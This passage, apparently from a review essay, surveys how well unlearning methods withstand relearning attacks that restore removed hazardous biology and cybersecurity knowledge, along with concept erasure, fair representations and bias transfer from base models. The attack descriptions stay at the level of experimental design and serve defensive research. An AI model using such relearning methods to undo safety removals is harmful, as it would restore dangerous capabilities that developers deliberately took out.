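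The choice of a single step came from experiments. Longer runs removed more knowledge at first but held up less well under relearning, which suggests that the later updates were the fragile ones. A single step also takes only 5 to 20 minutes, and the developer can rescale the stored update to try several strengths.

Most of the method's success comes from the filter. When Sondej and colleagues left it out, the same signal did not produce unlearning within the allowed damage. After follow-up tests, they recommended a different version from the one in their main experiments. It finds the directions from the retain set and divides by λ_i² instead of λ_i. Under some approximations, this version gives the greatest forgetting for a given change in behaviour on harmless text. That fits the reading above, that the important property of a direction is how much the model uses it on harmless text.

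### What remains after relearning

The evaluation covers three models, the largest with 15.7 billion parameters, and five forget sets. Three sets contain knowledge (WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity, and facts about ten famous people), and two contain tendencies (answering requests about animal abuse, and flattering users). To give every method the same disruption budget, the researchers stopped training once the model's next-word probabilities on Wikipedia text had moved a set distance from the original's (a KL divergence of 0.01). They then fine-tuned each model for ten passes over related harmful data, tested it on separate questions, and kept the worst result.

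They measured the average probability that the model gives each token of the unwanted answer. Compared with an unedited model after the same fine-tuning, RepSelect lowered this probability by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods, in all 15 combinations of model and forget set. The median was 10 times. For Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP biology, the figures in per cent were:

| Model | Before relearning | After hazardous text | After harmless biology text |
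|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.0 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| NPO | 13.7 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| RepSelect | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Fine-tuning on harmless text, which had undone RMU in the earlier experiments, barely affected RepSelect. Fine-tuning on hazardous text nearly doubled the probability, but left it at less than a quarter of the unedited model's. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and targeted the low-variance directions did worse than one who simply fine-tuned.

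However, the ratio between RepSelect and NPO here mostly reflects damage. The strict budget stopped NPO early, so it had removed very little even before relearning. When Sondej and colleagues made the budget 30 times larger, the other methods still stayed above 11%. RepSelect fell to 0.5%, but its MMLU accuracy also fell, from about 71% to 49%. At the standard budget, its MMLU loss was half a point or less on every model.

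The animal-abuse results are a better test of durability, because other methods matched RepSelect there before relearning and then lost almost all of their effect. RepSelect kept only a small advantage. After relearning, the probability per token was 13% lower than in an unedited model given the same fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues point out that the reduction compounds, since 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.1%, so a particular 50-token answer becomes a thousand times less likely. This calculation overstates the protection, because a harmful answer can take many forms and a user needs only one. On Llama, the probability after relearning was 17.8%, higher than the original model's 15.6% before any edit or attack.

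The gap between these results may be partly due to a difference in experimental design. For WMDP, the forget set included paraphrases of every fact in the final test, although the attacker saw only the other half of the facts. For animal abuse, the test examples appeared in neither the unlearning data nor the attacker's data. The WMDP result therefore shows that a developer can durably remove a list of known facts. Li and colleagues aimed to remove a whole field of knowledge using only a sample of it, which is harder.

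### A second test of the explanation

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. They measured how far unlearning moved a model's hidden states along each principal component, and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change in components with little variance, which they call minor.

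Under their theory, which approximates training as a linear process, T steps of relearning recover about 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of a component with variance σ², for some constant c. When relearning has restored 95% of the change in a dominant component, it has restored about 3% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. The formula alone implies that the minor component would catch up after a hundred times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that relearning would never reliably restore the minor components, because the training signals from different examples cancel out in those components.

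Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average direction and the top few components from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier method by two of RepSelect's authors that filters the updates. The attacker trained on 80% of the facts, and the table gives accuracy on the other 20%, in per cent, before and after relearning.

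| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

MCU alone improved RMU only slightly. Changing the loss doesn't confine the weight update to minor components, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and RMU's random target still pulls partly along the dominant ones. Adding a filter on the update produced a much larger gain. The best combination scored close to chance on biology and 64.5% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

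Xiao and colleagues also ran a control that strengthens the explanation. They kept the rest of the best combination unchanged but removed the same number of components from the middle of the list, or the same number of random directions. Accuracy after relearning was then about 37% on cybersecurity, compared with 31.6% when they removed the top components, and between 29% and 30% on biology, compared with 26.4%. Avoiding the dominant directions therefore helps more than avoiding arbitrary ones, though most of the improvement over plain MLP Breaking (55.8% and 58.8% after relearning) came from the CIR filter.

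These experiments suggest that it matters which part of the representation a control changes, not only whether it acts on the representation. RMU acts on hidden states and was easy to undo. RepSelect starts from an ordinary loss on the model's text, but its effect lasts longer because of which directions its update changes. Edits along directions that harmless text hardly uses last longer and do less damage to other abilities than edits along heavily used directions, which further training soon reverses. For a base model with many users, durability and low side effects may therefore go together more often than discussions of a trade-off between them suggest.

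### Removing a tendency

Toxic language is a different kind of target, because it is a way of writing and not a list of facts. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, use pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one toxic and one harmless. Their method, REPO, attaches a small network called a discriminator to the model's last layer. The discriminator tries to tell from each token's hidden state which kind of continuation the token came from. The language model trains against it, by minimising

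α·L_retain − (1 − α)·L_dom,

where L_dom is the discriminator's error and L_retain measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have drifted from the original's. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, toxic and harmless continuations look alike to it, and the head has less to go on in continuing a toxic passage.

The next table shows toxicity scores from an automatic rater on prompts outside the training data, before and after the models relearned from ten toxic examples. The original models scored 0.513 and 0.486. Circuit breakers, like RMU, redirect hidden states on harmful text.

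| Method | Aims at | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | Representations | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.215 → 0.257 |
| DPO | Outputs | 0.224 → 0.357 | 0.244 → 0.304 |
| NPO | Outputs | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.439 → 0.461 |
| RMU | Representations | 0.363 → 0.463 | 0.356 → 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | Representations | 0.332 → 0.678 | 0.412 → 0.402 |

REPO performed best on both models, but the other two representation-level methods, RMU and circuit breakers, did worse than DPO, which targets only outputs. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attribute the difference to precision. In their example, REPO changed the hidden states of toxic tokens and barely changed those of neighbouring tokens, while RMU and circuit breakers changed tokens indiscriminately. When they gave REPO's discriminator averages over several tokens, the changes spread to more tokens and the results got worse.

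REPO is specific in a different sense from RepSelect, since it targets particular tokens and doesn't try to avoid high-variance directions. Its result supports the general idea that a narrow edit lasts longer, but doesn't test the explanation based on principal components. The models were also small, and an attack with ten examples is much weaker than the one RepSelect was tested against.

Methods that remove facts may not work on tendencies such as toxicity. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained a toxicity probe at each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that most pairs of probes pointed in quite different directions. Reusing a loss designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. A loss that pushed hidden states at nine layers away from each layer's own toxicity direction reduced toxicity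 by 6% to 24% across four models.

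## Can one cleaned representation be safe for every later use?

Unlearning usually targets something that the developer wants no user to have. A sensitive attribute such as a person's sex is harder to handle, because it can make one decision unfair and be necessary for another. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed a general solution, training a representation to encode the data as well as possible while hiding who belongs to a protected group. They expected such a representation to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", a claim that *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) quotes and argues against. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) had a similar aim for data that third parties will use for unknown purposes. They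 found that the result depends heavily on which definition of fairness the designer trains for.

### Two definitions of fairness

*Demographic parity* requires a classifier to approve the same share of each group. For a classifier h and groups A and B, the gap is

|P(h = 1 | A) − P(h = 1 | B)|.

*Equalised odds* requires the same error rates in both groups. If FNR is the share of qualified people whom the classifier rejects, and FPR is the share of unqualified people whom it approves, the gap is

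½|FNR_A − FNR_B| + ½|FPR_A − FPR_B|.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in group B. A lender that predicts repayment without error satisfies equalised odds, but it approves 80% of A and 50% of B. To achieve parity, it could approve 65 people in each group, rejecting 15 in A who would repay and approving 15 in B who would not. The equalised-odds gap is then the average of 15/80 and 15/50, or about 0.24.

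### When different people apply

Lechner and colleagues call a representation adversarially fair if every possible classifier built on it is fair. They prove that no useful representation is adversarially fair for all populations, even when fairness is defined as demographic parity. If a rule approves some people and rejects others, it must approve someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population where half the applicants resemble the first person and half resemble the second, the rule approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

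Real populations are rarely so extreme, but a smaller change can also break the guarantee. Suppose a representation reduces each loan applicant to one bit. In the designer's data, 60% of each group has a 1, so every rule based on this bit approves the same share of each group. The table shows what happens when a lender approves everyone with a 1.

| Applicants | Group A: with a 1, total | Group B: with a 1, total | Approval rates, A and B |
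|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's data | 6,000 of 10,000 | 12,000 of 20,000 | 60%, 60% |
| First branch | 48 of 80 | 24 of 40 | 60%, 60% |
| Second branch | 60 of 80 | 10 of 40 | 75%, 25% |

At the first branch, group A is twice as large as group B instead of half as large, but parity still holds because it compares rates within each group. Lechner and colleagues illustrate their argument with a similar change in group totals (80 applicants and 37, against 10,000 and 20,000 in the training data). By their own definition, that change alone would not break parity. Parity fails at the second branch because different kinds of people apply within each group. The approval rate rises by 15 points in A and falls by 35 in B, producing a gap of 50. A designer who could limit how far each group's make-up shifts could therefore limit the gap.

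Equalised odds can fail even when the population stays the same. Suppose a representation supports perfect predictions of who will repay a loan (80% of group A and 50% of group B) and who will finish a training course (half of each group). Someone could admit people to the course according to whether they would repay a loan. For this rule to satisfy equalised odds, the share of repayers among people who would finish the course must be the same in both groups (x), and so must the share among people who wouldn't finish (y). Because half of each group would finish, the overall repayment rate would be (x + y)/2 in both groups, which contradicts the 80% and 50% rates.

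The general theorem applies to any two different tasks on the same population if at least one has unequal success rates between groups. No representation can then allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also make every possible classifier satisfy equalised odds on both. The proof leaves out a harmless exception. If one task is the exact reverse of the other, such as predicting repayment and predicting default, a representation that contains only the answer works for both.

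The theorem assumes a malicious user. Nobody who wanted an accurate course predictor would use loan repayment instead, and a perfectly accurate predictor automatically satisfies equalised odds. Lechner and colleagues distinguish malicious users from those who only want accuracy and those who want to be fair. A representation can be safe with a well-meaning user and unsafe with a malicious one. They also accept that a designer who knows the population can guarantee demographic parity, but they object that designers rarely know it in advance, because admissions offices and banks see different applicants every year.

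### What a designer can promise without knowing the task

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, study the case where the population stays fixed but the designer doesn't know the task. They measure how well a representation hides the group by α, the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. It is 0 if the groups look identical and 1 if a classifier can separate them perfectly. No attacker can guess the group from the representation with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two groups) above ½ + α/2. Whatever the task, no decision rule based on the representation can have a parity gap above α.

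Equalised odds also requires the representation to be informative about the task. Shen and colleagues measure this by β, which is 0 when the representation fully determines the right answer and 1 when it reveals nothing about it. If α and β are both zero, the gaps in demographic parity, equalised odds and several other fairness measures are zero. If α and β are small, the gaps are small, and a linear program gives the largest possible gaps. This guarantee doesn't cover tasks for which the representation is uninformative. A weak predictor for such a task can still be profitable, so someone might deploy it, though Shen and colleagues consider the limitation minor because they think nobody would deploy an inaccurate predictor.

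When success rates differ between groups, α and β can't both be zero. Their trade-off formula implies that if α is zero, β is at least the squared correlation between the group and the task, so hiding the group completely destroys some information about the answer.

In a test on US census records, the approach hid gender without using the income labels that a later user would want to predict. The best version cut an attacker's balanced accuracy in predicting gender from 84.6% to 57.3%, but it also cut balanced accuracy in predicting income from 81.1% to 68.1%. The parity gap fell from 0.177 to 0.029, below the guaranteed limit of 0.146. Among people with high incomes, the gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.096 to 0.038. The limit for that gap was 1, the largest value possible, so it guaranteed nothing. The limits also depend on an estimate of α from one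 attacking network, and a stronger attacker would raise them.

The results were better when the hidden attribute was unrelated to the task. In photographs of objects, where colour was independent of shape, the method reduced an attacker's accuracy on colour to 50.7%, and accuracy on shape rose slightly. A general-purpose cleaned representation is therefore most practical when the sensitive attribute is unrelated to what people want to predict, although the fairness problem is usually less serious then.

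### Erasing an attribute from linear predictors

Concept erasure guarantees only that an attribute is hidden from one type of predictor. A representation has *linear guardedness* for an attribute if no linear predictor can use the representation to predict the attribute better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that this holds exactly when all groups defined by the attribute have the same average vector.

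The proof uses convex loss functions, which are the usual way to score a predictor's errors. Under a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is never lower than its loss at the group's average vector. So if all groups have the same average vector, the predictor can do no better than give the same answer for every input. When the averages differ, it can reduce its loss by varying its answer slightly along the direction of the difference.

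Many transformations would make the averages equal, including replacing every vector with zero. LEACE finds the linear one that changes the vectors least. For two groups, with μ the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix (assumed invertible) and c the difference between the groups' averages, it can be written as

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates that average zero, with variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and the groups differ only in the average of the first coordinate. The formula replaces the first coordinate with a copy of the second. This removes the group difference but keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the first coordinate to zero.

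*LEACE* tests this on short biographies, using embeddings from the language model BERT to predict people's professions. After erasure, logistic regression, a linear classifier, could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier to the erased embeddings raised it to 0.158. Erasure makes the average embeddings of men and women equal across the whole population, which doesn't ensure that a classifier treats male and female nurses equally. A later user who trains a new classifier can therefore bring back much of the disparity.

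Even a minimal edit can make a model's predictions much worse if it removes a concept the model relies on. When the researchers erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

### Can erasure stop every predictor?

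A nonlinear predictor may still recover an attribute from a representation that is linearly guarded against it. In an example from Lechner and colleagues, members of group A have the vector (1, 1) or (0, 0), equally often, and members of group B have (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both groups average (½, ½), so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. But a rule that checks whether the two coordinates match identifies the group every time.

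This also happens in real embeddings. He et al. used LEACE to erase attributes from embeddings of celebrity photographs, then trained attackers to detect those attributes in the erased embeddings. They scored the attackers by AUROC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Linear attackers averaged 0.54 to 0.55 across four encoders, but small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

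Nonlinear erasers exist, but *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data was generated. For example, an embedding might contain an attribute in encrypted form, and a designer who can't decrypt it has no obvious way to remove it.

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that perfectly erasing a concept can't preserve harmless information. They want to erase harmful concepts from language models so that the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They base their claim on a theorem about all transformations, linear or not, that make a representation statistically independent of a concept. According to their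 theorem, the one with the least distortion replaces every vector with the same constant.

The theorem is false as stated. Let a representation consist of two independent coin flips, Z and B, where Z is the concept to erase. Replacing Z with ½ and keeping B makes the result independent of Z. The average squared distortion is ¼, compared with ½ for replacing both flips with a constant. The error in the proof is to treat a vector that is independent of the concept as constant once the concept is known, when in this example B still varies after Z is known.

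Yang and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than their theorem. They found that jailbreaks often succeeded against models edited with existing methods, and that the boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts looked curved. They therefore train models to write down any harmful concepts before answering, which is meant to make those concepts easier to separate with a linear boundary. These results suggest that faithful erasure is difficult in current language models, but they don't show that it is impossible whenever a concept is nonlinear.

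### What the permitted task already reveals

A shared representation with a known purpose has a more basic limit. In an example from He and colleagues, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The X-rays also show whether the patient has a chest tube, a drain that doctors often use to treat the condition. The hospital wants to support the diagnosis without revealing past treatment.

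The researchers used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Pneumothorax appears in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The difference, 0.77, measures how strongly the attribute (the tube) is associated with the task (the diagnosis), and is written β here (unrelated to the β of Shen and colleagues). Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore guess quite well who has a tube, with an AUROC of ½ + β/2, or 0.886. He and colleagues call this *imputation*. *Conditional leakage* is the information the embedding adds about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The hospital can try to prevent conditional leakage, but it can't prevent imputation if others can still make the diagnosis.

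LEACE ignores the diagnosis and makes the average representation the same for patients with and without a tube across the whole population, which He and colleagues call *global* guardedness. The alternative is *task-conditional* guardedness, where the averages are equal within each diagnosis. They prove that a representation can't have both if the attribute and the task are associated and some linear signal for the task remains.

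Suppose a linear score averages g₁ for images with pneumothorax and g₀ for images without, whether or not there is a tube. The overall averages for images with and without a tube then differ by

β(g₁ − g₀).

With g₁ = 1 and g₀ = 0, these averages are 0.88 and 0.11. Global guardedness requires them to be equal. That is possible only if β is zero or g₁ equals g₀, in which case the score is useless for diagnosis. A stronger, nonlinear eraser doesn't remove this conflict. If it makes the embedding fully independent of the tube, any score that still helps with the diagnosis must carry information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for the same reason.

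Global erasure therefore forces a useful linear score to shift between patients with and without a tube. If the score is normally distributed and separates the diagnoses equally well in both groups, the AUROC for telling treated pneumothoraces from healthy lungs without a tube falls from Φ(d) to Φ((1 − β)d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d measures the separation. Starting from 0.886, β = 0.77 gives about 0.61, matching the figure measured after LEACE. The method had made the detector worse at recognising patients who had already been treated. In the researchers' fuller calculation, which averages over all pairs of patients in different tube groups, the predicted loss was 0.146, compared with a measured loss of 0.128.

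### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. The hospital computes c₁, the covariance between the embedding and the presence of a tube among patients with pneumothorax, and c₀, the same quantity among patients without it. It then applies

r(x) = x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2}(x − μ),

where P projects onto the directions Σ^{−1/2}c₀ and Σ^{−1/2}c₁. This removes at most two directions and makes the averages equal within each diagnosis, at least on the data used to fit it. The hospital needs labels for both the tube and the diagnosis to fit the transformation, but can then apply it to new images without any labels. The association that the diagnosis itself reveals stays in place.

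The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. A good result is a high AUROC for detecting pneumothorax and a low one for the attacks.

| Test | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Finding tubes without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
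| Finding tubes within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding tubes within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear detector had lost under LEACE, with practically the same conditional leakage. Neither method stopped the neural network attackers. A hospital whose partners already use neural network detectors would gain little from switching to TC-LEACE, since LEACE had reduced the accuracy of those detectors by only 0.021.

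Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker scored 0.771, and the usual checks would have missed this remaining leakage. A linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE scores exactly 0.5 by construction. The attack without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone provides, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing extra. The same audit would also count permitted imputation as a privacy failure and so rate TC-LEACE as the leakier method.

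Another published method did worse than no protection. It subtracts the part of each embedding that a regression attributes to the sensitive attribute, which requires the attribute's label for every image. On the three encoders tested, this raised a neural network's AUROC for finding tubes within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142. Tubes are so strongly associated with the diagnosis that subtracting the average difference between images with and without them across the whole population shifts the embeddings too far within each diagnosis, which makes the tube easier to detect.

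The medical evidence covers only one pair of attributes. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, which leaves little data for estimating c₀. In an exploratory test, the researchers fitted TC-LEACE to the same embeddings the hospital would release. Linear attackers then did no better than chance within either diagnosis, and the neural network attacker's AUROC fell to 0.655. A custodian can do this when releasing a fixed batch of embeddings, but can't rely on it when continually adding new patients.

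To see how general the effects are, He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs. They treated one attribute in each pair as the permitted task and the other as the secret. The association between the two ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. Among pictures with the same task label, attackers kept 92% to 97% of their original advantage over guessing after LEACE.

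TC-LEACE helped only where the association was strong. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused when linear detectors compared pictures with and without the sensitive attribute. In the third with the weakest, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, its accuracy advantage was not statistically significant on the test chosen in advance, after correction for multiple comparisons. Designers therefore have good reason to use the task labels mainly when the sensitive attribute is closely tied to the task. They can also estimate the loss from LEACE before applying it. On CelebA, a prediction from the original embeddings explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this loss between pairs.

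### Does the designer need to know the later use?

A designer who promises only demographic parity needs to know the population but not the task. If the population changes, the designer can recheck the promise using embeddings and group labels from the new applicants. Promises about error rates, or about leakage beyond what a diagnosis reveals, depend on the right answers for a particular task, so checking them requires labels for that task, however carefully someone has cleaned the representation. The approach of Shen and colleagues lets a designer prepare for unknown tasks, but its guarantee is meaningless for a given task until someone measures how informative the representation is about that task.

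A custodian could release a separate version of the embeddings for each purpose, and TC-LEACE can produce these with little computation. But someone who holds two versions of the same embeddings can recover any direction that only one of them lost, because a projection loses only the directions it removes. The two-coordinate example of Lechner and colleagues has the same problem: either coordinate alone reveals nothing about the group, but the two together reveal it completely. A hospital that releases one version for pneumothorax and another for rib fractures would have to restrict access to stop recipients from pooling them.

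Erasure also protects people only if the recipient doesn't have their original data. All three encoders in the X-ray study are public, so anyone with the images could compute the unerased embeddings. Erasure is therefore better suited to a particular release, by someone who knows the patients and the permitted task, than to a base model that strangers will adapt to their own uses.

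## Does removing bias from a base model make the systems built on it fairer?

Other people use the embeddings from the hospital in the last section as they are, but developers usually fine-tune or prompt a base model, and either step could bring back a bias that someone had removed. The *bias transfer hypothesis*, named in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), is that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If it is true, repairing a base model once could make many systems built on it fairer.

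Answering this question requires measuring two kinds of bias. *Intrinsic bias* is bias in the base model itself, such as a preference for "he" over "she" in the sentence "___ is a surgeon". *Extrinsic bias* is a difference in how a finished system treats people, such as a recruitment tool that recognises male surgeons more often than female ones. Removing the base model's association between pronouns and jobs may not make the tool fairer, because the tool may never use that association or may learn it from the recruiter's own records. A fair tool also doesn't prove that its base model is unbiased. *FairNVT* (2026) points out that a classifier can meet fairness criteria while its embeddings still contain sensitive attributes, which can cause problems when someone reuses the embeddings.

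### Two early answers

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested what they call *upstream bias mitigation*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to detect hate speech, penalizing it whenever its answer depended heavily on a group name such as "muslim". They then discarded the classification head, kept the encoder and fine-tuned it on other data without the penalty.

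The table shows how unevenly the final classifiers raised false alarms across sentences that mention different groups. A lower score means a fairer classifier. The data come from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

| Preparation | First half of Gab, then second half | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier hate-speech training | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
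| Earlier training without the penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier training with the penalty | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Penalty during the final training instead | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The repair clearly carried over to new examples from the same source. On examples from a different source, most of the improvement came from the extra hate-speech training, and the penalty's added effect was no larger than the variation between runs. Applying the penalty in the final training worked much better in all three cases. In another test, which involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, the repaired encoder produced more gender bias than plain RoBERTa but less than an encoder given the same earlier training without the repair.

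Steed and colleagues also used RoBERTa, but changed the base model more directly. One of their methods, SentDebias, finds the directions that separate gendered words and subtracts them from the word embeddings. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed. SentDebias reduced the intrinsic bias, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even a model that started from random weights, with no stereotypes to pass on, showed nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93).

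In a regression, the ratio between the two recognition rates was more closely related to the fine-tuning data than to the base model. Reducing the base model's pronoun gap by as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio, compared with 6.5% for a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation. In a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, the base model mattered somewhat more than it had in the first. An increase of one standard deviation in its negative sentiment towards a group was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data.

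The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier not to rely on group names, in a task similar to the later one, whereas SentDebias removed associations between words. Steed and colleagues consider the earlier result consistent with their own because Jin and colleagues reduced bias by fine-tuning.

### Two sources of the same bias

Steed and colleagues found that correcting the fine-tuning data mostly failed to remove the bias. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left the pattern almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.94), as did removing every comment that mentioned an identity term from the toxicity data (0.93). After that removal, the pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because the word had appeared as an insult in its pretraining data. The pattern disappeared only when the researchers both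 removed these comments and started from random weights (0.09). That evidence is only suggestive, because models without pretraining performed poorly on this task.

These results make most sense if the base model and the fine-tuning data can each produce the bias on their own. Removing one source would then change little while the other remains, so an experiment that varies only one source would make that source look unimportant.

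### When developers adapt a model with prompts

A developer who only writes a prompt adds no fine-tuning data, so the base model should matter more. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues tested this in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) on Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model linked the pronoun to each occupation when the pronoun was male. They measured this first from the model's raw next-word probabilities and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts.

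Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. On a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. But correlation measures the pattern of bias, not its size. A plain prompt cut the larger Llama model's average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, while the direction of its bias across occupations stayed much the same.

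Prompts written to reduce bias were unreliable. Asking the smaller Llama model to explain stereotypes or reconsider its answer raised its average bias from 27.8% to between 29% and 30%. A method that first replaces terms with neutral placeholders reduced the model's average bias to 5.7% and the correlation to 0.69, but the same method left correlations above 0.9 in Falcon and Mistral.

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should make base models fairer, but they didn't remove bias from one and measure the effect. They acknowledge that their results show correlation, not causation. Their two measurements also test the same weights on nearly the same choice, so close agreement is unsurprising. The same caution applies to *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that match pictures with text. It found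 an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in the embeddings and bias in search results, but the searches used those same embeddings.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that anti-bias prompts failed in hiring tests once they added realistic details. Intervening inside the model worked better. They neutralised the directions for race and gender in the model's internal vectors while it ran, which kept bias below 2.5% in every scenario. Because this edit is made as the model reaches its decision, it doesn't have to survive any later training.

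### Unlearning a stereotype before the decision

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, provide the direct test that the prompting study lacks. They asked models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". Their method fine-tunes the whole model to minimise

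L = −λ₁L_unlearn + λ₂L_learn + λ₃L_gap + λ₄L_norm.

The first term lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, and the second raises the probability of the alternative. L_gap is the squared difference between the two probabilities, which stops the correction from going too far. L_norm keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts, and the λs set the balance between the terms.

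The researchers then adapted the original and repaired models to predict employment, income and credit risk from personal records written as text. The table shows results after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The stereotype gap is the difference in probability between the two answers, and the other columns show the gap in equalised odds between men and women.

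| Model | Stereotype gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Removing bias from a base model made the systems built on it fairer, but by much less than it reduced bias in the base model itself. The stereotype gap fell by 85% to 93%, while the equalised-odds gap fell by only 4% to 11% on the employment and income data. The credit results were more erratic, probably because that dataset is small. Across three fairness measures, 23 of 27 comparisons improved. In sign tests, the improvements were significant for demographic parity and equalised odds, but not for equal accuracy between men and women.

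Arzaghi and colleagues also tried correcting the later training data by adding a copy of each record with the person's gender switched. With a frozen Llama encoder and a new linear head, the demographic-parity gap on the employment data was 0.084. Repairing the base model alone reduced it to 0.071 and correcting the data alone reduced it to 0.080, but doing both reduced it to 0.014. Gemma and Phi showed the same pattern. It would make sense if either the base model or the later data can sustain the bias without the other. But the pattern didn't appear in the income data or the fine-tuned models, so this explanation can't be complete.

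### What later training overwrites

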